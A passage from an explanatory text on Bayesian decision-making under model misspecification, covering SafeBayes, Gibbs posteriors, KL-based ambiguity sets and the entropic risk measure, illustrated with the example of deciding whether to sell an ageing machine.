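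Grünwald and van Ommen choose the learning rate from the data with SafeBayes, a method that tests how well each rate would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their main experiments it did far better than the standard posterior when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse when the model was right. Estimating the learning rate by ordinary Bayesian methods, as one more unknown, failed. SafeBayes would not detect the ageing part either, because a constant X correctly describes one-period trials of new machines.

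A *generalised posterior*, also called a Gibbs posterior, goes further and replaces the log-likelihood with a loss function:

new belief ∝ prior × e^(−w × loss)

PSPO's weights have this form, with violations of the Bellman equation as the loss. The loss determines which model the posterior approaches. For the owner with records of complete lifetimes, the loss could be the squared difference between each recorded return and the value of running under a given X. The belief would then concentrate on X = 0.784, which gives the correct value of 3.39. But it would also put a new machine's chance of surviving its first period at 0.78 instead of 0.99, so the owner should not use this belief for any decision that depends on early breakdowns.

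Under the log-likelihood, a single observation to which a model assigns almost no probability can outweigh all the others. Jewson describes other losses that limit the influence of such outliers. But a loss function has no natural scale. Multiplying it by ten leaves the best-fitting model unchanged but makes the belief much narrower, so the decision maker must calibrate w for the spread of the belief to be meaningful.

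### Worst cases near the posterior

The remaining approach keeps the posterior but allows for error in it. The decision maker considers every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the posterior and maximises the expected return under the worst one. A set built around a posterior in this way is a *Bayesian ambiguity set*. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), which follows work by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, uses such sets to test how stable a decision is. It builds them around the posterior distribution of the unknown quantities that determine the loss.

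The choice of those quantities matters a great deal. Suppose the owner treats X as the unknown quantity and allows a divergence of up to 0.75. The worst distribution within that limit still gives the machine a value of about 7.5, because the distribution can only reweight constant values of X and so cannot describe ageing. If the owner instead treats the machine's lifetime as the unknown quantity, the same divergence allows early breakdowns to be much more probable. The worst value then falls to about 5, low enough that the owner would sell for 5.

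A related version allows any distribution q but charges for its distance from the original distribution p. The lowest total has a simple formula:

min over q of { E_q[G] + KL(q, p)/a } = −(1/a) × ln E_p[ e^(−aG) ]

The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure applied to the return G of a run. With a = 1, it gives the machine a value of 4.4, so the owner sells for 5. Applying it only across models, to each model's expected return, gives 8.2. Protection against a wrong model can therefore look just like ordinary aversion to noise, and it remains when the posterior is narrow.

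The size of the neighbourhood is hard to choose. It would need a divergence of 3.85 to contain the true distribution of lifetimes. A neighbourhood that large also contains distributions under which nearly every machine breaks down after one period, and its worst value is 1.01, so an owner this cautious would sell for almost any price. The smaller neighbourhood leads to the right decision here without containing the true distribution, but it would also make an owner whose machines do not age sell a machine worth 8.5 for 5. Trials of new machines cannot show which owner is right, so they cannot be used to choose the size.

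Recent decision theory treats this size as a separate part of a person's attitude. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) describes a rule that uses a belief over models, an attitude to ambiguity, and a number ε for the fear of misspecification. The rule first replaces each model's result with the worst result within a KL divergence of ε from that model, then combines these results using the belief and the attitude to ambiguity. The paper notes that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had already discussed combining attitudes to ambiguity and misspecification in one rule.

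Under such a rule, aversion to ambiguity loses its effect as the belief narrows to a single model, but ε stays the same however many observations there are. The owner of the ageing machine needed this lasting caution, but would still have to choose ε by judgement. It is also less clear how to compute a good policy for long runs under such rules. Benyamine and colleagues' theorem about Bellman equations assumes a single distribution over models, and they note that objectives with a set of such distributions would need a more general framework.
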